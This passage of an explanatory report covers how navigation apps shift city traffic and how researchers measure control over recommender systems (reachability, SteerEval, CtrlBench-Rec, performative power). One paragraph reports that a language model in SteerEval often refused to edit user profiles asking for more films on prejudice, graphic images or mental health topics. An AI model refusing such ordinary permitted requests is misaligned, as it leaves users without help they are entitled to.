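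The 80-minute pattern is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else stays put. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. With the shortcut open, the average trip at the optimum is slightly shorter than the original 65 minutes, but some drivers have longer trips than others.

| | Through A only | Shortcut | Through B only | Average |
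|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut closed | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | none | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | 65 min |
| Shortcut open, user equilibrium | none | 4,000 drivers, 80 min | none | 80 min |
| Shortcut open, system optimum | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min | 500 drivers, 45 min | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min | 64.7 min |

The price of anarchy is the average travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the average at the system optimum. Here it is 80 / 64.7, or about 1.24, so trips take about 24% longer on average when drivers choose their own routes. If the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with the number of cars, as in this example, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3. Travel times on real roads can rise much more steeply as the roads fill up, and then no such limit applies.

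The loss also depends on how busy the roads are. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the loss was largest, in relative terms, at intermediate levels of traffic. Drivers hardly slow each other down on nearly empty roads, and there are few better places to send them when every road is jammed.

### What an app adds

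An app that gives each driver the fastest route pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium. In Braess's example, it would show all 4,000 drivers the shortcut on the first morning. In a city where many drivers queue on one road because they don't know about another, the same advice could save almost everyone time. The theory therefore doesn't show whether apps help or harm a particular city.

An app can also make a quick road slow by recommending it to many people at once. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024) describe this as a "flash crowd effect" in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*. Suppose 1,000 drivers set off together and can choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes when empty, the second takes 12, and each takes a minute longer for every 100 cars on it. An app that uses only current conditions sends everyone down the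 first road, and the trip takes 20 minutes.

The owner could aim for the system optimum instead. But Arora and Kreidieh, engineers at Google Research, write in *The power of collaboration* (2026) that the leading navigation products optimise individual trips and that none yet optimises routes across the whole system.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated what happens in Florence, Milan and Rome as more drivers follow a navigation app. They used a year of GPS records, covering 2–5% of registered vehicles, to estimate how many people travel between parts of each city. Filtering for the Wednesday morning peak left 5,477 trips in Florence, 113,323 in Milan and 13,647 in Rome. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, including three TomTom settings (fastest,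 shortest and fuel-saving), and fed them into a traffic simulator. They could not include Waze or Apple Maps, which had no suitable public interface.

The researchers raised the proportion of cars that followed a navigation service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times with different cars. They measured carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions and route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car used. Diversity rose slightly at low adoption, by about 1% at most, and fell once adoption passed a threshold of roughly 25–50%.

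| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in route diversity at full adoption | −11.8% to −14.3% | −3.8% to −6.9% | −9.7% to −14.3% |
| Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |
| Adoption level with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic | 70–80% | 60–100%, depending on the service | 20–70%, depending on the service |

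In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions, and the reductions grew as more drivers followed their routes. In heavy traffic, the reductions usually peaked before full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that for most services the environmental benefits vanish beyond 60–80% adoption, but the results varied by city. Emissions rose above the no-app level only in Rome, for four of the six services and settings, by between 0.5% (TomTom's fastest routes) and 9.1% (Bing Maps). In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom settings still reduced emissions at full adoption, by 19–22%.

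The researchers suggest that the difference depends on where each city has spare road capacity. In Florence, the services moved traffic onto a main road that had been moderately busy, while in Rome they sent more cars down roads that were already full. A simpler simulation on a grid of identical streets supports the idea that crowding matters more than the concentration of traffic itself. When all the cars made the same trip, they used fewer streets as adoption rose, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first, the savings levelled off.

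TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed the same pattern as the others. A driver who takes one may reduce her own emissions, but if many drivers get the same suggestion, the resulting congestion can cancel out the benefit.

How people choose routes without an app is uncertain. To model their imperfect knowledge, the simulation multiplied the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing their routes. If this scatters drivers more widely than in real life, the study overstates how much the apps concentrate traffic. The results were consistent when the upper limit was 3 or 7.

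Real cities are also hard to place on the simulation's adoption scale, which measures the share of cars on the road following the advice at a given moment. The 91% in the RAC survey described earlier is the share of British drivers who used satellite navigation at least occasionally.

### Google's Salt Lake City simulation

Google's researchers reached a more favourable result in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), which also used a traffic simulation. They estimated that people using the app's live navigation in Salt Lake City saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. The study covered one day in December 2020 and left out trips of more than 20 minutes.

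The two studies are compatible because the Salt Lake City figures are averages for people who followed the app, while the Italian emissions figures are averages for all cars. As an illustration with invented values for the 40% and 4.5%, if 40% of drivers saved 6.5% of their time and slowed the other 60% by 4.5%, total travel time would rise slightly, provided that both groups made similar trips. The Salt Lake City study therefore can't show whether the city as a whole gained.

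The conditions also differed. December 2020 fell during the pandemic, and if traffic was lighter than usual, the Italian study's results would also suggest a benefit in most cases. Google's study tested live navigation, which can route drivers around a recent accident. Cornacchia and colleagues deliberately requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and couldn't respond to a jam in the simulation.

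*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, 2024) also used a simulation, comparing drivers who keep to their original route with drivers who change it mid-trip on an app's advice. Traffic improved when 30–60% of drivers took live advice. This also suggests that an app can be most useful to a city when only some drivers follow it, because the drivers who leave a jam don't all take the same alternative route.

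### Main roads and side streets

In the Italian simulation, apps moved traffic towards main roads and away from small streets, which seems to contradict the residents of Haywood Avenue. Others have described the opposite. In an article summarised by Planetizen (2018), the journalist Alexis Madrigal argued that apps were undoing the features planners had built into cities to nudge drivers onto some roads and away from others. The University of California, Berkeley, study that prompted his article found that in some scenarios apps could help an individual driver but make congestion worse overall. Cabannes (2022) likewise says in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* that apps have spread congestion through the road network.

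*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled the morning peak in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 7,000 kilometres of local roads received more traffic when all drivers could change route as conditions changed. Three-quarters of this length received fewer than six extra vehicles, but 110 kilometres, or about 1.6% of it, became newly congested. Most residents would notice nothing, while those on a few streets could have a queue outside their homes. Complaints are distributed in roughly the same way.

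Live rerouting probably explains much of the difference. On a normal day, the quickest route usually follows a main road, so advice based on typical traffic sends drivers there. When the main road jams, the quickest route may run through a residential street, but only an app that responds to the jam will send drivers that way. The same app could therefore concentrate traffic on main roads most days and spill it into side streets when those roads jam.

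Spreading traffic out can help some residents and harm others. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) cites an estimate that 98% of roads are underused. An engineer would see this as spare capacity, but many of the people who live on those roads probably like them that way. Concentrating traffic on the main roads, however, exposes the people who live beside them to more noise and pollution, as Cornacchia and colleagues point out.

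### Coordinating routes on real roads

Google has now tested coordinated routing in real traffic. Arora and Kreidieh describe a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments and added a penalty to them in the app's route search. When another route had a similar travel time and used similar types of road, the app became more likely to recommend it. The penalties altered under 2% of the trips Google observed.

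An ordinary A/B test would have worked poorly here, because drivers in the control group would also have had faster trips once others left the busy roads. Google avoided most of this problem by switching the whole city between the old and new routing on alternate days and comparing the two sets of days.

Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. A 30-minute trip entirely on affected roads would be only about six seconds shorter, but Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the lower fuel use could cut emissions by thousands of tonnes per city per year.

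The shape of the relationship between traffic and speed makes it plausible that a few diverted trips would help everyone else. Yang and colleagues use a standard formula for the travel time on a road:

time = t × (1 + η × (f / k)^ζ)

Here t is the time on an empty road, f is the number of cars, k is the road's capacity, and η and ζ set how sharply traffic slows as cars are added. With the commonly used values η = 0.15 and ζ = 4, a road at half capacity takes about 1% longer to drive than when empty, and one at 1.5 times capacity takes 76% longer. Moving 2% of the cars off the overloaded road cuts its travel time by more than 3%, and a half-empty road can take them with almost no delay.

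The experiment is the best evidence that an app's owner can steer a city's traffic as well as individual cars, though the account of it is Google's own. The figures measure road speeds, not how much time the diverted drivers lost or whether people living near the alternative routes noticed more cars. In Atlanta the change moved traffic from the central highway to a wider set of roads, mostly on the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh say that traffic on these roads did not slow down even with more vehicles, but residents care about more than speed. They do not announce a permanent version of the change.

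More ambitious schemes exist only in simulations. Antonov and colleagues have a central planner assign routes to all drivers at once. The number of possible combinations is too large to search quickly, so a neural network first picks out the roads that are likely to matter, and a conventional solver then has ten seconds to find good routes. Zhou and Han (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation*, divide the work between language models. One model spreads traffic between regions of a city, and others choose roads within each region. The researchers trained them with a weighted sum of two rewards:

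reward = α × (efficiency of this vehicle's trip) + (1 − α) × (efficiency of the network)

Whoever sets α decides how much each driver gives up for the others. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that a central router could save a lot of time overall by giving only moderate weight to the common good.

### Why drivers refuse

To reach the system optimum in Braess's example, the app would have to send 3,500 drivers on a 67.5-minute trip and 500 others on a 45-minute one. Any of the 3,500 could ignore the advice, take the shortcut and save more than 22 minutes. If enough did, everyone's trip would take 80 minutes again. People already leave recommended routes for much weaker reasons, such as a narrow street or bad lighting, as Samson and Sumi's drivers did. A driver who suspected that her app was giving her a slower route to benefit other drivers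 could also switch to a competitor.

Yang and colleagues propose recommendations that drivers have no reason to reject. In their model, the app gives each user a set of probabilities, such as a 60% chance of being sent down one road and 40% down another. The recommendation is incentive-compatible if no other probabilities would give that user a lower expected travel time, given what everyone else does. The app also predicts the routes of drivers who don't use it, since they use the same roads, and it can update its advice during the trip.

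Incentive-compatible advice works well for the 1,000 drivers who set off together. The app sends each driver down the first road with a probability of 60%, so about 600 cars take the first road and about 400 take the second. Both roads then take 16 minutes, and nobody gains by switching. The flash crowd took 20 minutes and the best possible average is 15.95, so the advice removes almost all the avoidable delay.

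Incentive-compatible advice doesn't reduce the delay in Braess's example, because the only pattern that gives no driver a reason to switch has all 4,000 taking the shortcut, for 80 minutes each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern, called a user equilibrium, generally doesn't minimise total travel time. Incentive-compatible advice can stop an app from overshooting, but it favours drivers' interests when they conflict with the city's.

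One compromise is to ask drivers to accept only slightly longer trips. Antonov and colleagues cite a method that limits how much longer an assigned route may be than the shortest one available. In its experiment, Google similarly chose alternatives with similar travel times. A driver is unlikely to notice an extra 20 seconds, but such a limit also rules out larger detours that might help the city more.

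### What a city can do

A city can change its roads and traffic rules more easily than it can change an app. When it restricts access to a street, drivers must comply, and navigation apps follow because they shouldn't recommend illegal routes. Leonia relied on this when it closed its side streets to outsiders. Many Italian cities have limited traffic zones, which keep most cars out of certain areas, and Milan has a low-emission zone that excludes some types of vehicle. Cornacchia and colleagues say that navigation services already take these rules into account.

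The restrictions therefore appear to work on the streets they cover, if the city has the legal power to impose them and the map includes them. A roadside sign is not enough if nobody updates the map, as the farmer in Wingate discovered. The app also still guides drivers through the rest of the network, and the concentration in Florence, Milan and Rome occurred with all the zones in force.

A city can also close a road to everyone. In Braess's example, closing the shortcut would save each driver 15 minutes. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, congestion in the area fell. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. These cases don't prove that drivers had been choosing routes badly, because people also stop making some trips by car when a road closes. After a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, more cars used the other bridges, but the total number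 crossing the river fell.

Charging for busy roads changes drivers' incentives directly, and Antonov and colleagues list it among the ways to bring individual choices closer to the system optimum. At the optimum in Braess's example, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars. One more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 22.5 minutes in total. Suppose the city charges drivers, for each narrow road they use, an amount of money they value as much as 22.5 minutes. A driver on the shortcut then spends 45 minutes on the road and pays charges equivalent to another 45, while everyone else spends 67.5 minutes and pays the equivalent of 22.5. Both totals are equivalent to 90 minutes, so nobody wants to switch, and the average trip takes 64.7 minutes.

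The app can do this without a new objective. It needs only an accurate list of the charges and an estimate of what a driver's time is worth. But drivers face 90 with the charge, compared with 80 without it, so they are better off only if the city returns enough of the money or spends it on something they value.

Data-sharing programmes are voluntary. Google says that it has partnerships with 108 cities in Brazil, and that Campo Grande uses the data to monitor progress towards its targets for main corridors. A city can use such data to find a bottleneck and then change things it owns, such as traffic lights. Google's Project Green Light uses AI to help cities adjust the timing of those lights. The number of partner cities shows that data sharing is popular, but not that it has reduced congestion. The company also decides what to share, and a city that finds an app is sending too much traffic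 down a street still cannot change the app's route.

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that cities simulate their traffic with and without navigation apps to see whether the apps bring more cars past schools and hospitals. A city could then ask the companies for specific changes. The researchers say this fits with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to public security and well-being. But the Act does not let a city order a different route, so a request would work only if the company was willing or the European Commission took an interest. Piscataway's mayor already knew which street was affected and at what hour, but he says the state's approaches to companies such as Waze produced no results.

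## How controllability is measured

Measuring control requires comparing what a system does after a particular party acts with what it would have done otherwise. A count of the cars on Haywood Avenue lacks this comparison, so it does not show how much control the town, the drivers or Waze have over the traffic there. Researchers have devised several measures that make the comparison, mostly for recommender systems. These measures test the actions of different parties, so a system can score well on one and badly on another.

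### What a user could reach

Reachability is the most formal measure of a user's control. It is the highest probability that the system will recommend a particular item to a particular user, over all the actions the system permits her to take:

reachability = max over permitted actions a of P(system recommends the item after a)

The permitted actions might be rating new films or changing old ratings. Suppose a film service uses matrix factorisation with two hidden attributes. It scores a film by multiplying each attribute by the viewer's taste for that attribute and adding the products. Film A has the attributes (1, 0), film B has (0, 1) and film C has (0.5, 0.5). For a viewer with tastes of 0.9 and 0.7, A scores 0.9, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.8, so the service recommends A. She can get the service to recommend B by giving poor ratings to films like A until her taste for the first attribute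 falls below 0.7. She can never get it to recommend C, because C's score is always the average of the other two and so can't be higher than both.

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, treated reachability as a yes-or-no question, so A and B would be reachable and C would not. Some recommender systems also choose partly at random. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore used probabilities. If the service shows the top-scoring film 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, the viewer's position is as follows:

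| Film | Probability if she does nothing | Highest probability she can achieve | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Lift is the highest probability she can give an outcome, divided by its probability if she does nothing. This distinguishes control from luck. Film C turns up one time in twenty, but nothing she does makes it more likely, so its lift is 1.

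Dean and colleagues audited models they had trained on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In a model with 16 hidden attributes, they could confirm only about 60% of the 10,681 films as reachable for users who had rated fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 attributes, the figure was about 99%. Both figures are lower bounds, because the test can miss a reachable film. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. A service that never recommends a film will collect few new ratings for it, so the film may stay unreachable.

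Adding attributes to a model makes more films reachable in principle, but a user then needs control over more ratings to reach them. Larger models therefore gave more control to people who had rated many films and could edit those ratings, while smaller models gave more control to people with short histories. Users who could respond only to five new films could reach slightly more of the catalogue when those films were random than when they were the ones the model predicted they would like best. A service that shows people only what it predicts they will like may also limit their ability to change what it recommends.

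Curmei and colleagues used the same idea to find biases that users cannot correct. They compared matrix factorisation with a model that scores a film by its similarity to films the user has already rated. Both were more likely to show films with high average ratings when users took no special action. In the similarity model, the correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being shown was still 0.94 under the most favourable user actions, so no user behaviour could remove the bias. With matrix factorisation, such actions reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57.

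They also proved that an owner can make every item reachable without losing accuracy, by adding one more hidden attribute. In the example, the service could give film C a third attribute of 0.7 and set every viewer's taste for it to zero. No score would change, but a viewer could raise that taste and bring C to the top by giving high ratings to films with the same attribute. The proof assumes that users can rate a varied enough set of items and can choose any number as a rating, which a five-star scale doesn't allow.

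An item can be reachable but very hard to get. The viewer who wants film B might have to give bad ratings to films she loves, and she would have to know that this works. Dean and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty as the gap between the ratings a user would have to give and her existing or predicted ones. Both studies cover only one round of recommendations, and exact calculations require a copy of the model. For a closed system like TikTok's, researchers can try many actions and see which items appear, but they can't prove that an item is unreachable.

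### How far a signal moves the feed

Researchers without access to the model can still measure what a signal does to a live feed. A simple formula is:

response = 1 − (topic's share of the feed after the signal ÷ its share without the signal)

A response of 0 means the signal changed nothing, 1 means the topic disappeared, and a negative number means the topic became more common. Mozilla's results for YouTube, which approximate this measure, were 0.11 for "Not interested" and 0.43 for "Don't recommend channel".

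A signal's score depends on what the user would have done without it. TikTok's "Not interested" button scores 0.84 against accounts that kept watching cooking videos, but 0.70 against accounts that skipped them. The higher score applies to someone who would otherwise keep watching the videos, and the lower one to someone who was already skipping them.

A control's best possible response is usually below 1 unless the control works as a filter. Suppose a topic makes up 30% of a user's feed and 5% of the feed on a new account. If the system forgot everything it had learned about her interest in the topic, its share would fall from 30% to 5%, and the response would be 0.83.

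Persistence is the part of the response that remains some time after the user stops sending the signal:

persistence = later response ÷ initial response

Suppose a user's button presses cut a topic from 30% of her feed to 6%, a response of 0.8. A month after she stops pressing the button, the topic is back up to 12%. Meanwhile, it has fallen to 24% on a matching account that never used the button, perhaps because fewer people are posting about it. The response is now 0.5, so persistence is about 0.63 (0.5/0.8). Without the matching account, a researcher would compare 12% with 30% and overstate persistence at 0.75. The researcher also has to specify what the user does during that month, because skipping the topic and watching it again are signals too.

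### SteerEval: editing a written profile

Benchmarks are standard tests, usually on stored data, that let researchers compare systems without trying them on users. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested recommenders that keep a profile of each user in ordinary words. A language model wrote each profile from the user's film ratings on MovieLens. The researchers then edited the profile, for example by adding that the user does not want to see mysteries, and compared how the system ranked 100 films before and after the edit. Half of the films matched the subject of the edit and half did not.

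Each ranking's score, called the AUC, is the proportion of all possible pairs of one matching and one non-matching film in which the matching film ranked higher. It is 1 if all the matching films come first, 0 if they all come last and about 0.5 if the order is random. With 50 films of each kind, multiplying the change in AUC by 50 gives the average number of places the matching films moved.

The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as one for films in which a dog dies. The researchers tried each request on ten users, for a total of 940 tests of "show more" and 940 of "show less".

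| How the system ranked the films | Change in AUC after "show more" | Change in AUC after "show less" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with a sentence added to the profile | +0.048 (2.4 places up) | −0.027 (1.3 places down) |
| Language model, with the whole profile rewritten | +0.059 (2.9 places up) | −0.038 (1.9 places down) |
| Embeddings, with a sentence added | +0.064 (3.2 places up) | +0.047 (2.4 places up) |
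| Language model told which films match, with a sentence added | +0.130 (6.5 places up) | −0.168 (8.4 places down) |

With a language model and an added sentence, films moved in the right direction on average for 89 of the 94 subjects after "show more" and for 76 after "show less". Zhou and colleagues conclude that steering generally works but acknowledge that the effect is small. It is very small for someone who wants to avoid a subject. Films on that subject moved down by little more than one place in a hundred on average, and films in which the dog dies by about a twentieth of a place.

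The embedding method, which ranks films by how closely their descriptions match the profile, moved unwanted films up the list. The researchers suspect that mentioning a subject, even to reject it, brings the profile closer to films about it. A profile that rejects mysteries would then match them more closely than one that never mentions them. CTRL-Rec's embeddings may handle negation better because they learn from a language model's judgements.

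The last row of the table helps to explain the weak results. When the researchers added to each film's description whether it matched the request, the effect of "show less" became six times as large overall and ten times as large for content warnings alone. Much of the failure therefore came from missing information about the films' content. A short plot summary seldom mentions details such as a dog's death, so an owner who wants such requests to work may need better labels more than a better ranking model.

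The researchers left out another 53 content warnings because the language model often refused to edit the profile or misunderstood the request. They suspect its safety training was the cause, since most of these failures occurred when they asked for more films involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. Including these warnings hardly changes the averages, but the failures show that a user's control can depend on rules the model's developer wrote for other purposes.

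The 940 tests in each direction involve the same ten users, so they provide less evidence about differences between people than a reader might expect from the number of tests. Films on the subject a user wants to avoid are also unlikely to make up half of a real catalogue.

### CtrlBench-Rec: simulated users with a goal

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, a separate group, tested whether users can steer a system by what they choose, without giving it any instructions. Their benchmark, CtrlBench-Rec, uses simulated users called agents, which a large language model controls. It has three tasks:

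- **Target discovery:** get the system to recommend as many items as possible from a chosen category, such as film noir.
- **Interest shaping:** move a user's profile towards a chosen mixture of interests.
- **Popularity:** get the system to recommend less popular items.

The researchers tested five recommendation models using film ratings from MovieLens and data on toys and games from Amazon. NARM and SASRec predict the next item from the order of a user's history, while TwHIN-BERT and BGE match items by their embeddings. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, writes search terms based on the user's history.

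The method starts with 100 agents, groups those that behave alike and merges their profiles, until about 26 remain. The main score for target discovery is coverage, the percentage of target items that at least one agent found. This table gives coverage for the film data after 20 rounds:

| Model | About 26 merged agents | 26 random agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 3.7% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
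| SASRec | 9.0% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 12.1% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| BGE | 27.4% | 23.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 10.1% | 20.1% |

Zhou and colleagues claim that their merged agents outperform 100 random agents, but the random agents covered more targets on all five models. The claim appears to rest on a summary figure of 6.63% for the random agents, which matches none of the five results. They acknowledge elsewhere that the larger group can achieve higher coverage. The merged agents beat an equal number of random agents on every model, and they needed fewer clicks per target found than the group of 100.

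Random agents can succeed without trying to steer anything, which weakens coverage as a measure of control. A system that recommends a wide variety of items will score well even if it ignores what users want. Lift avoids this problem by comparing deliberate actions with the default. Coverage also combines what all the agents find, so it overstates what any one user could find.

In a longer test of 200 rounds, the merged agents' coverage levelled off at about 55%, and no other method did better. Like any result from trying a limited number of actions, this is a lower bound on what users can reach, because different agents might have found more. Zhou and colleagues call it a strict upper bound and conclude that the system cannot reliably retrieve almost half of the targets, but the test can't establish that.

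After 20 rounds, the merged agents had found only 3 of the 44 film noir titles (6.8%), which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the genre. But coverage of romance was even lower, at 6.4%, although the data contain more than ten times as many romances. The researchers suggest that romances vary so much that their embeddings have no clear centre to steer towards. A simpler explanation may be that 20 rounds are too few for 26 agents to find 471 romances. They found about 30, ten times the number of films noirs they found.

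In the interest-shaping task, an agent with an established taste for romance and thrillers tried to move its profile towards action films. The profile changed little at first, then shifted clearly around the ninth round. The profile was based only on the items the agent chose, not on everything the system offered, so the result partly measures the agent's persistence. In the popularity task, the merged agents found obscure films faster than random agents early on, but after 40 rounds all the methods had found few of them.

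### What an owner can predict and cause

A company can easily change its feed's output, so a better test of its control is whether it can predict the result. Before launching a change, its engineers can write down the effect they expect and later compare it with what happened. Suppose they expect a new ranking weight to cut views of clickbait by 20%, but an A/B test finds a cut of 5% and an unexpected increase in angry comments. A record of many such forecasts and results would show how often the engineers predict even the direction of an effect correctly. Outsiders can rarely compare forecasts with results, because companies seldom publish their forecasts.

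Another useful measure is how long a fault lasts, including the time the owner takes to notice it and correct it and the time the output takes to recover. These times can differ greatly. Twitter reduced the multiplier on Musk's posts within about a day, but Facebook didn't cut its 2018 reshare weight until 2020. The dates alone don't show how much of that delay Facebook spent discovering the problem and how much it spent deciding what to do. After Meta lifted its limits on political content, Italian politicians' view counts recovered slowly and only in part. A company could therefore report a quick correction while the damage continued.

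Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

power = max over company actions f of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a measure of a person's behaviour, such as how many minutes of political videos she watches each day, z_f(u) is the same measure after the company takes action f, and E is the expected value. Suppose a new ranking makes half of all users watch ten more minutes of political videos a day and the other half ten fewer. The average viewing time doesn't change, so an A/B test that measured only the average would find no effect. But the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) is ten minutes, so the company's performative power is at least ten minutes.

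A platform's true power over its users is hard to measure because doing so requires identifying the most powerful of all its possible actions, and nobody can observe the same person both with and without a change. But any well-measured effect gives a lower bound. X's ranking moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in an experiment, so its power over the opinions of users like those in the experiment is at least that large.

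Hardt and colleagues propose another lower bound that outsiders can calculate. If people click on an item more often just because it is in the top position, the company can change what they click on by rearranging the screen. Published studies of this effect can therefore be used to calculate the bound without access to the ranking model.

The measure is meant to help competition authorities, who often struggle to define a digital platform's market. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and personalisation increases it. Competition reduces that power, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes can have none. If this applies to social media, letting users choose rankings from other providers, as Bluesky does, could limit a platform owner's power even if the owner's own controls still had little effect.

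Performative power measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a change that backfires counts as much as one that succeeds. A platform can therefore have high performative power without good control. Facebook's 2018 formula, for example, had a large effect on what publishers posted, but not the effect the company said it wanted.

Performative power is also relevant to Russell's claim that feeds learn to change their users. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little of this power can gain little by steering people rather than predicting their existing behaviour. Low power would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, while high power would show that a feed could benefit from changing its users, but not that it had learned to do so.

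### An equivalent measure for navigation

*Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the concept of performative power to traffic, where it means how far a platform can shift traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes. To estimate it, researchers would count the vehicles on each street each hour, with and without a change in the app's predictions or routes.

Google's experiment in ten US cities came close to measuring the company's control over traffic by recording how new routing affected average speeds. It tested only one modest change, so the result is a lower bound on how much Google could affect traffic. Residents would also want to know how many extra vehicles used each street.

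A town could use the response formula to measure its own control. Suppose 300 cars an hour use a residential street at rush hour, and a new turn restriction cuts this to 120 while traffic on similar streets elsewhere stays the same. The response is then 0.6. The town should also count the cars on neighbouring streets, because the other 180 may have moved there. It should count again months later to see whether drivers have found a way round the restriction.

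Reachability would be a misleading measure for drivers, because a driver can make the app propose almost any legal route by adding enough stops. A more useful measure would record how many steps this takes and whether a setting such as "Avoid tolls" stays on for the next trip. A resident who doesn't use the app has no permitted actions, so her lift is 1 by definition, regardless of how much traffic passes her house.

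The time taken to correct a fault matters more in navigation apps than in most feeds, because a wrong map can kill someone. Companies could publish how long they take to act on reports of closed roads and missing bridges. According to the lawsuit in the Hickory case, the map had not been corrected two years after a resident's report.

### Whether the results hold up

Reachability studies, SteerEval and CtrlBench-Rec all use stored data that includes film ratings from MovieLens. This makes their results easy to compare and repeat. But a film's content doesn't change, while people who post on social media adapt to the ranking. Stored data also cannot show how a real person would react to new recommendations. Zhou and colleagues say that SteerEval does not measure whether a steering request keeps working as someone continues to use the system.

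Simulated users allow longer tests, but they behave differently from people. An agent in CtrlBench-Rec pursues its target for as many rounds as the researchers choose, while a person may get bored, change her mind or click on something unrelated. A system that responds well to the agent may therefore respond less well to a person.

Tests on live products avoid some of these problems, but their results can go out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues used sock-puppet accounts in January and February 2025 to repeat parts of two earlier studies. Each test compared two accounts that differed in one respect, such as whether they liked videos. The accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

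Several of the earlier findings no longer held in 2025. One of the original studies had found that the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar, but the new study found 10%. Following a creator had been the strongest signal in the earlier studies, but watching had more effect in the new one. Watching beyond 75% of a video had previously made little further difference, whereas in 2025 watching videos for four times their length had a strong effect. The share of videos that matched an account's interests, about 36%, was still within the earlier range of 30–50%.

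TikTok's recommender system may have changed, but it is hard to be sure. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data under the GDPR, most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The recommender system may never have received these signals, which would explain why they seemed weaker than watching. At least one of the earlier studies was also flawed, because its accounts watched less of the videos they were supposed to be interested in than of the others.

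The choice of measure also affected how much location seemed to matter. Mosnar and colleagues judged how similar two feeds were by comparing the hashtags on their videos. When they counted the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, feeds from different countries were far less similar than feeds within the United States. When one matching hashtag was enough, the gap was much smaller, with similarity of about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

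Repeating the audits took nine person-months of work. The code from one earlier study was incomplete, and the link to the other's code did not work. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages during the research and banned five accounts towards the end of the tests, then 15 more afterwards. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests within a short period and got similar results, so the method seems reasonably stable. They recommend repeating audits regularly, publishing the code and simulating users more realistically. Figures for how well a control works, including those for TikTok's "Not interested" button, should therefore be cited with their dates.

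### What each measure requires and misses

| Measure | Whose control | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and lift | User | The trained model for exact results; test accounts for lower bounds | Whether a real person would find or accept the necessary actions |
| Response | User, or a town for traffic | Matching accounts, or traffic counts with a comparison street | Side effects on other topics or streets |
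| Persistence | User, or a town for traffic | The same, over weeks or months | Depends on what people do after the signal stops |
| SteerEval | User who edits a written profile | A recommender that accepts written profiles, and labelled films | Lasting effects and live feeds |
| CtrlBench-Rec | Groups of simulated users | A system that agents can use repeatedly | Confuses variety with control; real users' behaviour |
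| Predicted against observed effect | Owner | Internal forecasts and test results | Effects that nobody chose to measure |
| Time to detect and correct a fault | Owner | Internal logs, or dated public reports and corrections | Faults that nobody notices |
| Performative power | Owner | An experiment, or studies of how position affects clicks | Whether the change was the one the owner wanted |
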